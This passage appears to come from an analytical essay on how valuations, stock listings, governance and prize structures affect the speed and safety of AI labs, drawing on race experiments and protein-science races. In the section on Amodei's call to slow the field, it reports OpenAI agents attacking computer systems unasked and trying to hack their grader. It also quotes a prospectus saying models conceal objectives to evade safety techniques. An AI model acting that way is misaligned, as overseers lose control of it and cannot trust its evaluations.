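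Investors have pressed a lab to change its structure more openly than they have pressed it to move faster. In 2025, the Japanese investment company SoftBank agreed to put $40 billion into OpenAI, but could cut this to $20 billion if OpenAI did not reorganise as a more conventional company by the end of the year. OpenAI completed the change that October, removing a limit on what investors could earn.

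Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested in June that Anthropic's duty to weigh the public interest could lead some investors to discount its shares. Yet Anthropic sold the shares above the range it had first proposed. Either the buyers did not mind its promises to be careful, or they did not expect those promises to reduce profits much.

### How a high valuation could slow a lab down

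A valuable lab has more to lose, but as explained above, this makes it more careful only to the extent that it would keep that value if another lab won. It would keep its cash, for example. Suppose Anthropic's $1.75 trillion valuation came entirely from its chance at a winner-take-all prize, and a shortcut would raise that chance by five percentage points. Anthropic would then accept up to a 7.9 percent chance of disaster to take the shortcut. If $250 billion of the valuation were instead cash that a disaster would wipe out, it would accept up to 6.8 percent. This effect shrinks as the lab spends the cash on chips, because it is exchanging money it already has for a better chance at the prize.

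### Disclosure and lawsuits

A listed company must tell investors about the serious risks it knows of, and shareholders can sue if its prospectus misleads them. Anthropic spent about 94 of the roughly 300 pages in its prospectus on risks, Nolan reports. It warned that increasingly autonomous systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention". It said its own models "write a large and growing share of our code" and do more and more of its research, including its safety research. It also said the models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, for example by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result".

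Such statements give regulators, customers and rivals information that a private company could have kept to itself. But they also protect the company, because disclosure rules penalize a lab for hiding a risk, not for taking it. An investor who has read 94 pages of warnings will find it hard to claim after an accident that the company didn't disclose the danger.

Shareholders could make a lab's safety promises harder to break. On the day Anthropic listed its shares, Dario Amodei said the company would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident its systems were safe, and that it would not bend to business or political pressure. If Anthropic then released a model against the advice of its own safety staff, shareholders might argue that he had misled them. They would need to show that the promise was specific enough to rely on, and American courts often dismiss suits over general statements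 of good intentions.

### Customers who want reliability

Kahn reports that about 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay based on usage. These customers could leave soon after a serious failure, which gives the lab a reason to test its products, but they could leave just as quickly for a rival with a better model. Whether their freedom to leave rewards care or speed depends on which they notice sooner. They can see right away that a model is more capable, but they may never learn that careful testing prevented a catastrophe.

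Some customers also object to a lab's restrictions. Anthropic refused to let the American government use its models for every lawful purpose, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026, President Trump said he had ordered federal agencies to stop using its technology, and the Department of War later labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Nolan reports that a district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but that an appeals panel upheld the label in September. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that the dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" and make other customers delay purchases or buy elsewhere.

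The dispute was about what the models are allowed to do, not how quickly Anthropic builds them. Still, it is one of the better-documented cases of a lab accepting a commercial cost for a principle, and it happened while investors were bidding up the company's value.

### Shareholders who own every lab

An investor who owns equal stakes in three competing labs gains nothing when one takes the prize from another. In Gan's model, such an owner would accept any delay worth more than 0.25 percent a month, the same threshold as under a common rule.

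A fund that also invests in the rest of the economy has even more reason for caution. Suppose it has $30 billion in AI labs and $970 billion in other companies. A shortcut would make the labs 5 percent more valuable but carries a 1 percent risk of a disaster that would destroy them and a fifth of the fund's other holdings. The shortcut would add $1.5 billion to the value of the fund's stake in the labs, but the expected loss is about $2.3 billion. An investor with the same stake in the labs and no other holdings would have an expected loss of only about $0.3 billion, and so would want to take the shortcut.

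Some evidence suggests that shared ownership affects how hard companies compete. Azar, Schmalz and Tecu (2018), in *Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership*, estimated that shared ownership raised ticket prices on the average US airline route by 3 to 7 percent. Other economists have disputed the result, and setting fares is very different from deciding when to train a model.

Index funds, which hold shares in every company on a list, are becoming shareholders in Anthropic. Reuters cites an estimate that they could buy up to 30 percent of its shares by the end of 2026. But the funds will have little say in how the company is run, because the founders keep a majority of the general shareholder vote.

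### Who can resist the shareholders

Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) describes a Long-Term Benefit Trust whose "financially disinterested" trustees elect a majority of the company's directors. Together, the trust and the founders' special share prevent outside investors from replacing management if they think the lab is moving too slowly. The founders and trustees can ignore a falling share price for years.

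The trust is less secure than it looks. It chooses four of the seven directors, but NPR reports that the founders can dissolve it if all seven founders agree and a majority of voting shareholders approve. Tallarita imagines a dispute over whether to hold a model back for a few months of extra tests, in which the founders and employees, who have the most money in the company, join forces to neutralise the trustees. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety.

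Anthropic's legal duty to balance profit against the public interest allows its directors to slow down. It does little to make them, because under Delaware law only shareholders with a large enough holding can sue to enforce the duty, not the members of the public whom a careless release might harm.

This kind of control protects whatever the founders want, and Amodei has explained why he wants to lead. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he argues that a careful company can pull its rivals towards better practices, an effect he calls a "Race to the Top". He writes that this works better for the company in front, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". He says Anthropic has many times given up revenue or large parts of its lead for its mission. If so, its founders' control has already cost shareholders money, but he also gives the founders a reason other than profit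 to stay ahead.

### From dropping a pledge to asking for limits

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, saying that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead" (quoted by Mark). This fits the hypothesis that labs hurry because of what they would lose to rivals. It fits less well with the idea that valuable companies become cautious, since investors had just put $30 billion into Anthropic. But Anthropic also argued that a lab that fell behind could no longer do useful safety research, so its leaders might have made the same decision with no profits at stake.

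By September, Amodei was calling for the whole field to slow down, for two reasons he gave in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was helping to build its own successors. The second was that a group of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems without being asked to and had tried to hack the program that graded their work. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents with similar faults could take over much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

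He proposed three steps. Anthropic committed to the first, which was to give outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's. The second was for companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and the third was to seek an agreement with authoritarian governments. He wrote that a coordinated strategy would give labs time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

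That is close to what the race models predict, because a lab that slows down together with its rivals keeps its odds of winning. If having more to lose were enough to make Anthropic careful, it would not have needed its rivals to slow down too.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race at the time and preparing to sell shares. He argues that even if Amodei's concern is genuine, the industry should not be left to regulate itself. A company in the lead has something to gain from a speed limit. If it is six months ahead and a rule halves everyone's speed, its rivals need a year to reach its current position.

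Three developments between February and September could each explain why Anthropic changed its position. Its valuation rose several-fold, so it had more to lose, it overtook OpenAI and had a lead to protect, and its leaders came to think the danger was closer. Amodei mentions only the danger, and the timing of the incident supports his explanation, but the other two developments would also have given Anthropic reason to make the same change.

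In November, the month it listed its shares, Anthropic went further. Amodei rejected a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", but he proposed laws that would include speed limits to prevent AI from improving itself without restraint, and he said Anthropic had already taken first steps towards following such rules. On the day of the listing, he said the company was driving at 90 miles an hour when it could drive at 200. If that is true, Anthropic is already giving up speed on its own, which would be the best evidence so far for the more cautious hypothesis.

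Outsiders cannot easily check the claim that Anthropic is holding back. Huamani reports that METR, the evaluator, found Anthropic developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because of help from AI. That finding is compatible with the claim, because a lab that could now go more than three times as fast can double its speed and still be holding back. To test the claim, METR would need to know how fast Anthropic could have gone.

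Many former allies did not believe it. On the day of the listing, more than 100 people protested outside Anthropic's headquarters, demanding a ban on AI that builds more powerful AI. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, as saying that many researchers he knew thought Anthropic was "the most likely company to get everyone killed". Anthropic replied that it remained true to its vision of putting safety and humans at the centre. Its critics object mainly to its speed and to what it is building, and they could be right about the danger even if the share price did not contribute to it.

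On November 30, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed in *People must remain in control of the future* that labs agree on how far AI may exceed human abilities, so that people keep control of their future. Under the proposal, labs would have to put safeguards in place before each step up, Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. According to NPR, Altman had recently described the rivalry between labs as a "race dynamic in the fog of war" and said it was bad. OpenAI had put off its stock market listing, so it was not under pressure from public shareholders when it made the proposal.

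Like Amodei, Altman and Brockman asked for limits on everyone, which again fits the race models. Each proposal matches its company's position. Anthropic was ahead in revenue and suggested limiting how fast AI improves, which would preserve a lead. OpenAI was behind and suggested limiting how capable AI may become, which would let a follower catch up while the leader waited at the limit. This could be a coincidence, and people can sincerely favour a rule that also suits them. But it means labs could agree that a limit is needed and still disagree about which one.

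### Attempts to limit the prize

In 2019, OpenAI tried to limit the profits its investors could earn. It had begun as a non-profit and needed more money than donors would give, so it set up a company, controlled by the non-profit, in which investors could receive only a fixed multiple of what they put in. The limit for the first investors was 100 times, so someone who invested $10 million could receive up to $1 billion. Anything beyond that would go to the non-profit.

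OpenAI removed the limit on investors' profits when it reorganised in October 2025. Investors received ordinary shares, and the non-profit kept control and a stake of about 26 percent. In May, Altman had told employees that the limit made sense when it seemed one project might dominate AI, but not in a world with many successful AI companies. If he was right, no company could still earn the largest profits that the limit was meant to restrict. SoftBank's $20 billion was another good reason to remove it.

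Capping the prize does not necessarily make a lab more careful. The bridge company with $100 million in tolls would accept a 12 percent hazard for a prize of $3 billion. Capping the prize at $300 million reduces this to 7 percent, because the tolls are then larger relative to the prize. A company with no tolls would accept 13 percent with or without the cap. OpenAI was like the company with no tolls, so a smaller prize would not have given its investors much reason to slow down.

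Once OpenAI's investors reached the cap on their profits, they would have gained nothing from further progress but could still have lost everything in a disaster, so they should have wanted OpenAI to stop taking risks. But the cap was 100 times their original investment, so they were a long way from reaching it. Even then, all the additional profit would have gone to the non-profit, which controlled OpenAI.

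OpenAI also moved quickly while the cap was in force. It released ChatGPT in 2022, which pushed Google to move faster too. Altman told the United States Senate in 2023 that he had no equity in the company. A lab can evidently race even when its investors' returns are limited and its chief executive owns no shares.

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) proposed a similar idea for the whole industry, in which AI companies promise in advance to give away part of any extraordinarily large profits. In the paper's illustration, a company would give away nothing from profits up to 0.1 percent of world output, 1 percent of profits between 0.1 and 1 percent of world output, 20 percent of profits between 1 and 10 percent, and half of anything above that. If world output is $125 trillion, a company with a yearly profit of $2.5 trillion would give away about $261 billion. One that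 earned as much as Alphabet does now would give away less than $500 million. A company might sign because the promise costs little unless the company becomes richer than any in history.

The clause is mainly meant to spread the benefits of AI, but it could also slow a race, depending on who receives the money. Suppose the three drug developers agree that the winner will give half of the $300 million patent to charity. A developer that cares only about profit still accepts a risk of 17 percent, because its gain from the shortcut and its possible loss have both halved. If the winner instead pays that half into a fund that the three developers share equally, each surviving developer gets $50 million whoever wins, and the winner gets another $150 million. The risk a developer accepts then falls to about 9 percent.

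Money that goes to charity could have the same effect if the leaders of every lab cared about the charity as much as their own profits, because a rival's win would then fund something they valued. But a leader who trusts only their own lab with very powerful AI would still want to win, and neither a cap on investors' returns nor a windfall clause would remove that reason.

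## What experiments and scientific races show about prizes and haste

OpenAI moved quickly while it capped its investors' profits, but nobody can rerun those years without the cap to see whether it would have moved faster. In an experiment, researchers can run the same race with a small prize and with a large one, and compare the risks people take. They must keep the danger of each shortcut the same, as well as the money a player keeps by surviving, regardless of who wins.

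Suppose two players are tied, and each has 100 points that only a disaster can take away. A shortcut raises a player's chance of winning from 50 to 60 percent. By the earlier formula, a player who cares only about expected points should accept a risk of disaster of up to 1.8 percent for a prize of 20 points, and up to 9.1 percent for a prize of 200.

Players must risk losing the 100 points. If they start with nothing, or keep their points even after a disaster, the acceptable hazard is 16.7 percent for both prizes. An experimenter would then find that prize size makes no difference, even if the theory is right.

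### A race for £2

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired people recruited online and asked each to run a company in a technology race. In every round, both players choose at the same time between Safe development, which moves their company forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moves it 1.5 steps. From the fifth round on, the race has a 20 percent chance of ending after each round, so it lasts nine rounds on average and the players don't know which round will be the last.

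Whoever has gone further at the end wins 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. In each round, players also earn 1 point each if both choose Safe and 2 each if both choose Unsafe. If they choose differently, the Unsafe player gets 2.4 and the Safe player gets 0.6. Choosing Unsafe therefore adds 1.4 points per round, or about 3 pence, whatever the other player does.

At the end of the race, only a player who wins or ties can suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback is the share of rounds in which that player chose Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent. With a maximum of 60 percent, someone who chose Unsafe in a third of the rounds has a 20 percent chance of losing everything.

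These rules give a player the following average earnings, in points, in a nine-round race:

| Choices | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both players always Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Unsafe once, against a rival who is always Safe | 109 | 103 | 99 |
| Always Unsafe, against a rival who is always Safe | 109 | 49 | 12 |
| Both players always Unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |

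Even at the highest risk, a single Unsafe choice pays well against a Safe rival, because a lead of half a step wins the whole prize. The temptation to make that first Unsafe choice is about as strong at 90 percent risk as at 60 percent, so people might well behave similarly at both levels.

The experiment had 98 participants at the 10 percent level, 105 at 60 percent and 138 at 90 percent. From the second round on, excluding a few people with missing data, participants chose Unsafe 64.0 percent of the time at the 10 percent level, 55.8 percent at 60 and 56.4 percent at 90. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would be more careful at 90 percent than at 60, but found no difference. They had also expected people's choices in a separate gambling task to predict who would take more risks in the race, but those choices did not predict it.

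The researchers added the 10 percent group later, after seeing how the first participants behaved. Its higher rate may be a response to the lower danger, but the groups also differed in other ways. South Africans made up 69 percent of the 10 percent group and only 23 percent of the 60 percent group. In regressions that control for nationality, age and sex, the differences between the risk levels are not statistically significant.

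The finding in the paper's title came from an unplanned analysis by Fernández Domingos and Han. When both players had just chosen Safe, falling one step further behind raised a player's odds of choosing Unsafe next by about a third. This evidence is fragile because it is barely significant, and it loses significance if the regression leaves out each player's first choice. When a player had just chosen Unsafe, the estimate is reversed, and players who were ahead were more likely to choose Unsafe again.

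The rules also give a player who is behind a reason other than fear to choose Unsafe. Someone who expects to lose can collect the extra 1.4 points a round without risking a setback. For a player who is sure to win a nine-round race at the 60 percent level, each Unsafe choice adds almost 7 percentage points of risk, an average loss of about 7 points. This matches the earlier calculation, in which a firm that is sure to lose and has no other profits should accept almost any risk.

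The rival's last move predicted a player's choice better than position in the race did. The odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.3 times as high after the rival chose Unsafe as after the rival chose Safe. But each choice depends on the whole history of the race, so this does not prove that one Unsafe choice caused the next.

The experiment cannot show how the size of the prize affects behavior, because the prize was 100 points in every group. Doubling it would not have helped much, because that would also have nearly doubled what a winner could lose. A setback could not reduce the £2 that participants received for taking part.

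### Language models in the same race

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had AI language models play the same game for the same fixed prize of 100. Over the first five rounds, people had chosen Unsafe 56 percent of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5-nano chose it 17 percent of the time, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 chose it 22 percent and Claude Opus 5 33 percent, and three of Google's Gemini models ranged from 73 to 83 percent. GPT-5.4-nano came close to the human average at 54 percent, but its runs varied far less than individual people did.

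Some models responded much more strongly to the level of risk than people did. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time at the lowest risk level and almost never at high risk.

The effect of falling behind depended on the model and the prompt. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe in 33 percent of its decisions when it was last and 20 percent when it was leading. When the prompt described the company's executive as a risk-taker, it chose Unsafe in 50 percent of its decisions when last and 63 percent when leading. Pham and colleagues suggest that the pattern reversed because players that often choose Unsafe get ahead by doing so, so the leaders tend to be habitual risk-takers. The same selection effect could influence the human results.

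Changing the executive's described attitude from the most cautious to the most daring, while keeping the prize and rules the same, raised the rate of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. In a separate test, a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but worked out how a move would change the race only 22 percent of the time.

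Neither experiment shows how companies behave. In one, strangers played for about £2 in a roughly 20-minute session, and in the other, software answered prompts. A cautious answer from Claude in a game is not evidence about how cautiously Anthropic would train its next model.

### Contests that vary the prize

A software contest run with a large life sciences company is closer to a test of the prize itself. Graff Zivin and Lyons, in *The Effects of Prize Structures on Innovative Performance*, compared contestants competing for a single prize with others competing for the same total divided among the ten best entries. The single prize produced significantly more novel entries, and the difference was much larger for teams than for individuals. *The Size of the Prize Affected Technology Innovation Competition* (2020), a summary from the paper's publisher, the US National Bureau of Economic Research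 (NBER), attributes this to greater risk-taking.

This comparison suits the winner-take-all question because it changes how much depends on winning while keeping the total prize the same. But the contestants risked only that an ambitious idea might not work. A failed entry wasted some of their time and harmed nobody. A single prize also rewards long shots whether or not anyone is in a hurry, since a solid but unremarkable entry earns nothing. The contest is therefore good evidence that winner-take-all prizes encourage boldness, but it provides little evidence about whether they make people skip safety checks.

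Higher stakes do not always change behaviour as expected. In a randomised tournament among students, De Paola and co-authors found that larger gaps between prizes did not improve performance and hurt students who disliked risk.

Competition can also make people take risks that do not benefit them. In *No Guts, No Glory*, Eriksen and Kvaløy (2017) designed tournaments in which the best strategy was to take no risk. In the most competitive version, fewer than 10 percent of participants followed it in the first rounds, and most of those who were playing badly took more risk as the game went on. Participants took less risk when they had fewer competitors, and when the experimenters stopped showing them what each round's winner had done. The experiment varied how competitive the tournament was, not the prize. Still, it suggests that the acceptable hazard, which assumes people calculate correctly,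 may understate the risk that competitors take.

The laboratory patent race in *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity* seems to contradict the idea that falling behind causes haste. Players invested most when they were tied, less when they led and least when they were behind. As with the trailing firms discussed earlier, the explanation is probably that investment uses up a player's money, whereas an Unsafe choice in Fernández Domingos and Han's game brings in more right away.

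### Races to solve a protein

Scientists race for credit over years, with their careers at stake. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) study structural biologists, who determine the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. Most of them grow a crystal of the protein, pass X-rays through it and fit a model to the resulting pattern. Spending more time usually improves both the crystal and the fit, but it also gives a rival the chance to publish first.

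The field is unusually easy to measure because a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, records key dates and scores every structure on the same scientific criteria, such as how detailed the data are. Hill and Stein combine three of these scores into a quality index. They measure a protein's *potential* by predicting how often other scientists will cite its structure, using only facts available beforehand, such as the organism it comes from and how many papers already discuss it.

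Proteins near the top of the range of potential (the 90th percentile) were about 60 percent more likely to be the subject of a race between teams than proteins near the bottom (the 10th). Scientists finished work on the high-potential proteins about two and a half months (11 percent) sooner, and the quality of that work was 0.7 standard deviations lower. The measure of time starts when scientists collect the X-ray data, so it doesn't include any haste in growing the crystal.

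The quality gap might exist because important proteins are harder to solve, but adjusting for protein size, since larger proteins are harder, shrinks the gap by only about a tenth. Structural genomics groups, which are publicly funded teams that try to cover as many kinds of protein as possible, provide a better check. They publish papers on only about a fifth of their structures, compared with more than four fifths for other scientists, so they have less to gain from being first.

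On proteins with low potential, the two groups of scientists did work of similar quality. As potential rose, the structural genomics groups took slightly longer, while other scientists took less time and the quality of their work fell more. If high-potential proteins are harder by the same amount for both groups, this difference is the effect of competition, which made scientists finish those proteins more than four months sooner and lowered the quality of their work by 0.4 standard deviations. These estimates may be too low, because the structural genomics groups probably care a little about being first too.

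Hill and Stein also ran a survey experiment with 309 structural biologists. They asked each to imagine a project and varied the details at random. Those who expected to publish in a leading journal estimated a 72 percent chance of a rival team, compared with 57 percent for those who expected a more modest journal. In a second question, scientists who thought a rival was likely said they would finish in 11 months, compared with 17 months for those who thought a rival was unlikely. Those who thought a rival was likely also planned about 3 percent fewer quality checks. The pattern was broadly similar among more than 8,000 scientists in a range of fields, though people may not do what they say in a survey.

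The first question varied the prize and measured expected competition, and the second varied competition and measured haste. Neither directly tested whether a larger prize causes haste when the number of rivals stays the same. In Hill and Stein's model, it does not, because a more important protein increases the credit for the first and second teams in the same proportion, which leaves the best time to publish unchanged. The haste comes from the extra rivals that an important protein attracts.

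If AI works the same way, larger expected profits could make labs move faster by drawing more competitors into the race, even if the money alone would not change any existing lab's pace.

### What a scooped team loses

Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, found that these races end in a result "far from a winner-take-all division of credit", although scientists often describe them as winner-take-all. They studied 1,611 races in which two or more teams had finished the same structure before any of them published. The team that published second, or was "scooped", received 21 percent fewer citations, but its paper still got 44 percent of the pair's total.

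Citations can be divided in the same way as AI profits. Each team can count on 44 percent of them, and only about 12 percent depend on who wins. Competition still lowered quality in this field, so people may hurry even when only a small share depends on winning, as in Gan's model.

A scooped team loses more than citations to the scooped paper. That paper was nearly 20 percent less likely to appear in one of the top ten journals, and the team members' later work received 20 percent fewer citations, or 34 percent fewer for newcomers. The 44 percent figure also applies only to near ties. Top journals rarely, if ever, accepted a paper submitted after a rival had published, so a team well behind could lose much more.

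Scientists also overestimate the prize. In a survey of 822 structural biologists, the average respondent expected a scooped paper to receive 59 percent fewer citations than the winner's. If that were true, about 42 percent of the credit would depend on winning, more than three times the real share. Respondents put the chance of being scooped between submission and publication at 27 percent, but in the data it was 3 percent. They may have hurried because they thought the contest was much harsher than it was. Leaders of AI labs who expect one company to take all the profits could be making a similar mistake, and they have no record of past races to check their expectations against.

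Reputation mattered as well as speed. A prominent lab received 65 percent of the citations when it beat a little-known lab and 54 percent when it lost to one, so being first gained it only 11 percentage points. An AI company with a trusted brand might likewise lose little by releasing a model second, at least if customers can wait.

### From proteins and points to AI labs

The finding most likely to apply to AI is that skilled professionals work faster, and somewhat less carefully, when they expect a rival to finish first. Scientists showed this both in what they did and in what they said they would do, and AI researchers have similar training and reasons to want credit. But a four-month delay in solving a protein does not predict how large the effect would be in training a frontier model.

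The danger in all these studies was small. A player in the race game could lose a few pounds, and later teams replaced many of the rushed protein structures, closing about three quarters of the quality gap. These repairs were expensive because a better structure usually requires a new experiment, and Hill and Stein put the cost since 1971 at between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion. An AI lab can also repair a chatbot that makes mistakes, but it could not repair a catastrophe. People might be far more careful when the damage is permanent, or they might be less careful because they have never seen such a disaster happen. Experiments with small, frequent setbacks cannot settle which is true.

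In the race game, only the player who took a risk could suffer the setback. A catastrophe at one AI lab could also ruin its rivals, so the game may understate how much risk a lab would take for the same prize. Rushed science is a little closer to AI because it partly harms others, such as drug developers who need precise structures. The banks that grew fast before 2008 also endangered others, but nobody could vary the banks' prospects while holding everything else fixed.

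An experiment could come closer to the labs' situation by giving both players some money to lose and letting one player's setback ruin them both. The experimenter could then keep those rules fixed and vary only the prize.

The labs' repeated dealings with each other would be harder to reproduce in an experiment. The participants were anonymous, could not talk to each other and played one short race. Labs have known each other for years and can negotiate, hire the same auditors or ask for a common law. People in the experiment tended to copy their rival's last move. Two players who always copy will keep choosing Safe if both start Safe, and Unsafe if both start Unsafe. If one starts Safe and the other Unsafe, they swap choices every round. Copying by labs could sustain restraint, but only if they can see each other's moves and have both already begun to slow down.
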